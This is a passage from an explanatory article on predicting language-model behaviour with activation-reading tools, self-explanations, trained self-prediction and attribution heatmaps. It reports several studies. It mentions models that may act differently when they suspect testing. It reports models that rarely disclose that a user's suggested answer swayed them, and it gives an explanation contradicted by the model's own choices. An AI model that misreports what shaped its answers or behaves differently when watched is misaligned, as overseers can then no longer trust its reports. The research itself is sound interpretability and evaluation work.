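The predictor, Claude Opus 4.8, read the original prompt, the response and the proposed edit, and estimated the probability that the edit would matter. In other runs, it could also make up to five calls to a tool that reads the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while processing text. There were three such tools:

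- an activation oracle, which is a model trained to answer questions about activations;
- a natural-language autoencoder, which describes an activation in words;
- a sparse autoencoder, which breaks an activation down into features with short labels.

Karvonen and colleagues repeated the test with two other predictors. The AUC values on 1,294 questions about Gemma were:

| Information | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
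|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool improved any predictor's predictions, and two made Gemini's much worse. The tools changed Claude's yes/no answer on 8% to 16% of the questions, but their output mostly repeated what the transcript already contained. It usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but hardly ever contained a claim that one caused the other. An automated judge found such a claim in the natural-language autoencoder's output for only three of the 479 edits that had changed the behaviour.

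The autoencoder's descriptions could also mislead. A user asked what goals people set on the streaming site Twitch, and Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc", which the user had not mentioned. Gemma had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool, and changing that default stopped the behaviour. But the descriptions mentioned famous streamers, which suggested that the name came from Gemma's own knowledge. With these descriptions, Claude's probability that changing the default would affect the lookup fell from 0.56 to 0.32.

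None of these tools produces token attributions, so the experiment does not show that attribution scores would fail the same test. Karvonen and colleagues also excluded any tool that changes the prompt, because using one could come close to running the experiment whose result it was supposed to predict. That rule would exclude ablation scores, but perhaps not gradients.

The comparison with a transcript-only predictor still matters for attribution, because a heatmap adds numbers to words that the predictor can already read. If Claude can guess from the script that the parameter names caused the mistake, a high score for "max" adds no information. Reading alone gives an AUC of about 0.81, and to improve on that, the scores would have to correct mistakes that a careful reader makes.

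Karvonen and colleagues point out several limits. Their questions are a proxy, since anyone able to run the model could test the edit directly. Most of the behaviours are fairly simple, such as a coding mistake or an odd choice in a story. Developers often use these tools on harder questions, such as whether a model acted differently because it suspected, without saying so, that it was being tested, which no clean edit to the prompt can settle. Nobody knows the highest achievable accuracy, because some effects may be unpredictable without running the model. They conclude that causal claims based on such tools are only "suggestive evidence" for now.

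### Asking the model for its reasons

Models' own explanations have done better. Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. Each model read a short description, such as a patient's age and symptoms, answered a question about it and explained its answer. Five other language models then predicted its answer for a similar case, with and without seeing the explanation. The test used 7,000 pairs of cases from seven datasets, covering subjects such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas.

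Explanations made the predictions more accurate for all 18 models, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. The normalized gain ranged from 0.11 to 0.37 across models, and from 0.06 (moral dilemmas) to 0.43 (diabetes) across datasets.

Any sensible explanation might help a predictor, whoever wrote it. Mayne and colleagues therefore replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. They did this for the three strongest models in each family, with these normalized gains:

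| Model family | Own explanation | Another model's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 0.342 | 0.312 |
| Gemma 3 | 0.350 | 0.332 |
| GPT-5 | 0.359 | 0.317 |
| Claude 4.5 | 0.302 | 0.280 |
| Gemini 3 | 0.329 | 0.302 |

In every family, a model's own explanation was more useful than another model's, by a statistically significant 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, so the explanations contain some information specific to the model that wrote them. But another model's explanation still produced 88% to 95% of the gain, so most of the benefit comes from reasoning that any capable model could supply. Hong and Roth found a similar pattern when they swapped chains of thought.

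Some explanations made predictions worse. For the ten models that Mayne and colleagues examined, between 6% and 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. For example, in one moral dilemma, continuing straight would kill four men and swerving would kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, on the principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women changed places, it chose to swerve, contrary to that principle.

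Explanations may help less with ordinary text than with these uniform records, just as LIME helped Hase and Bansal's students less with text than with tabular data. The predictors were also not the strongest available, and a stronger one might need the explanations less or use them better.

Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, tested whether models report that something in the prompt changed their answer. They gave eleven leading models factual questions together with an answer suggested by the user, and required the models to end each response by naming any supplied information they had relied on. To test whether the suggestion had mattered, the researchers removed it and looked at four new answers. They counted the suggestion as influential if the model had given the suggested answer originally but gave it at most once in the four new answers. This is leave-one-out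 ablation with the whole answer as the target.

Nine of the eleven models named the suggestion in only 1% to 31% of the cases where it had influenced their answer. GPT-5 mini named it in 71% of those cases, but also in 65% of the cases where it had made no difference. Balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy on the two kinds of case, was between 0.50 and 0.66, where 0.50 is guessing. A reader who used these statements to predict what a model would have answered without the suggestion would often be wrong.

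### Training models to predict themselves

Training improves these statements. Zhou and colleagues trained four open models on their own responses, with the final statement in each corrected to match the measured influence. Balanced accuracy ranged from 0.49 to 0.80 before training and from 0.85 to 0.90 afterward.

A simple rule can achieve part of that accuracy by assuming that the suggestion influenced the model whenever the answer matches it. This rule scores 0.76 to 0.89 because models rarely give a wrong suggested answer unless the suggestion influenced them. The rule is useless when every answer matches the suggestion. Three of the trained models still scored 0.74 to 0.82 on such cases, which is better evidence that they had learned to tell influence from agreement.

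After training, a model outputs its answer and a report of what influenced it in the same run, whereas ablation needs extra runs for every piece of information. However, the reports contain more errors. When a prompt contained two conflicting pieces of information, balanced accuracy was only 0.75 to 0.79, and training hardly helped with information in the system prompt. Zhou and colleagues still treat rerunning the model as the reference standard.

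Karvonen and colleagues trained two Qwen models on a wider range of edits. Each model was given its own earlier response and a proposed edit, and learned to predict whether the edit would change its behaviour. The model with 8 billion parameters was trained on about 37,000 questions, and the one with 397 billion on 40,000.

They then tested the models on a kind of question absent from the training data. A user describes a personal conflict and gives an opinion on who was in the wrong, and the model has to predict whether removing the opinion would change its verdict. Before training, the smaller model always answered yes. Afterwards, it answered yes in 82% of the cases where removal changed the verdict and 9% of those where it didn't. The larger model became better at ranking the cases but still answered yes far too rarely, identifying only 11% of the cases where the verdict changed.

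On new CHIVE questions, both trained models came within 0.03 AUC of Claude Opus 4.8, which had only read the transcript. A Llama model trained on the same data about the smaller Qwen model predicted that model's behaviour as well as the Qwen model itself did. The training therefore seems to teach facts about Qwen's behaviour that a different model can also learn.

*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) reached the opposite conclusion. In its experiments, models trained to predict the effects of removing parts of their own input predicted these effects more accurately than other models did. Karvonen and colleagues are unsure why the results differ, but suggest that the advantage may be fragile or may need more training data to appear across such varied behaviours.

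### Comparing the costs

The methods differ in the access they need and in how much computation they take:

| Method | Access to the model | Computation |
|---|---|---|
| Running the new prompt | Ability to send prompts | One run, or about 30 to measure how often a behaviour occurs |
| Reading the transcript | None | One run of a predictor |
| Asking for an explanation | Ability to send prompts | One run of the model and one of a predictor |
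| Gradient scores | The model's parameters | One forward and one backward pass |
| Leave-one-out scores | Ability to send prompts, usually with output probabilities | One run for each part of the prompt, plus one |
| ContextCite scores | Ability to send prompts, with output probabilities | 32 or more runs |

A developer could use the 32 runs that ContextCite requires for one prompt to test 32 edited prompts directly. Gradient scores take much less computation, which is why Tenney and colleagues chose them for a tool that updates while the developer works. But a developer who can compute these scores can also run the model on the new prompt.

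Attribution scores could still save computation if one heatmap replaced tests on hundreds of new prompts, but only if the scores predicted the model's behaviour on those prompts. The experiments on new questions give little reason to expect that.

Direct tests can take little human effort. A CHIVE investigation with 10 to 15 edits cost about $1.90 in fees for the investigator and judge, not counting the runs of the model under study. Collecting the smaller Qwen model's training data cost about $26,000, an expense that makes sense only for someone who needs very many forecasts.

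### When running the model is not enough

Direct testing works badly for rare failures. If a model gives a dangerous answer to one query in a million, a test with 10,000 queries has only about a 1% chance of finding a failure, but a billion user queries would produce about a thousand failures.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured how likely each test query is to produce the unwanted behaviour. They found that the highest of these probabilities rises predictably as the number of queries grows, so they could forecast behaviours such as helping with dangerous chemical synthesis for up to a thousand times as many queries as they had tested.

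Knowledge of a model's internal structure could in principle predict rare behaviour with far fewer samples than random testing needs. *Competing with sampling*, by the Alignment Research Center, gives the example of a catastrophe that happens only if three conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million. If the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. Finding one by random testing would take about 10¹⁸ samples, but estimating the probability of each condition separately would take only about three million in total. The separate estimates are enough only if we know that the conditions are independent, which an understanding of the model would have to establish.

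This research is at an early stage. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied small transformers, and one of their approaches searches for inputs that produce the rare output. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports estimates that beat sampling without running the network, but only for wide networks with random parameters. Attribution scores cannot replace these methods, because a heatmap for one prompt does not show how often a failure occurs across all prompts.

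### Using scores to choose an edit

A developer who has found a failure may not know which part of the prompt to change. Attribution scores can help the developer choose where to start. The scores don't have to be right every time, because running the model on the changed prompt will show whether the change fixed the failure.

Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, looked for such clues in mistakes on common benchmarks. They found the first wrong token in a response and used AttnLRP to score how much each prompt token contributed to the difference between the wrong token's logit and a correct token's. In one example, the user forbids commas, but a small Qwen model is about to use one. The word "commas" in the instruction should count against the comma, and it clearly does in a larger Qwen model but not in the small one. A developer might respond by making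 the instruction more prominent.

On average, masking about two of the highest-scoring tokens was enough to stop the model from making its mistake. Tan and colleagues suggest using the scores to decide which parts of a prompt to rewrite. For three of the four benchmarks, they judged that the heatmap showed what had gone wrong in most of the cases they analysed, but many of the mathematical mistakes remained unexplained.

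These cases were a favourable selection, because Tan and colleagues kept only the mistakes that replacing a single token would correct, about 196 of 926. They knew the right answer when they interpreted the heatmaps. Masking a token also differs from rewriting an instruction.

Researchers can also get ideas for edits without attribution scores. Karvonen and colleagues examined four cases in which earlier researchers had used a natural-language autoencoder to find the cause of a strange behaviour. In one, a model replied in Russian to an English prompt because some of its training examples paired translated prompts with untranslated responses. In all four cases, two older Claude models, given only a description of the behaviour, included the reported cause among their first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts. Four cases are not many, but anyone who gets a useful idea from a heatmap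 should check whether a language model would have suggested it anyway.

A model can also propose edits to its own input. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) asked ten Llama and Qwen models to change a text as little as possible so that their own answer would flip, then ran the models on the edited text. Each doubling of model size was associated with a 12-point increase in how often the edits flipped the answer. When the models first had to name the words behind their answer, their edits were smaller and closer to what human annotators had highlighted, but flipped the answer less often.

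The arithmetic prompt from Tenney and colleagues shows why the run has to decide. The Learning Interpretability Tool's *Prompt Debugging with Sequence Salience*, a tutorial for the same software, gives the details. A carnival booth makes $50 a day from popcorn and three times as much from cotton candy. Over five days, it pays $30 in rent and $75 for ingredients, so it earns:

5 × (50 + 150) − (30 + 75) = $895

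The prompt already contains the intermediate results, $1,000 and $105, and the model only has to subtract one from the other. A small Gemma model sets up the subtraction correctly but answers $995. The developer then proceeds as follows:

1. The heatmap for the wrong answer is spread almost evenly over the two relevant numbers and all the earlier results.
2. The prompt also contains calculator annotations, such as "50*3=150" in double angle brackets. The developer suspects that these distract the model.
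3. If so, deleting them should concentrate the scores on the relevant numbers and correct the answer.
4. The developer deletes them and runs the model again. The scores concentrate as expected, but the answer is still wrong.

The tutorial's restaurant prompt gives the opposite result. Correcting the faulty onion soup example fixes the recommendation about the quiche, but the heatmap looks largely the same. In both cases the developer used the scores to find a reasonable edit, but the new heatmap would have been a poor way to tell whether the edit had worked.
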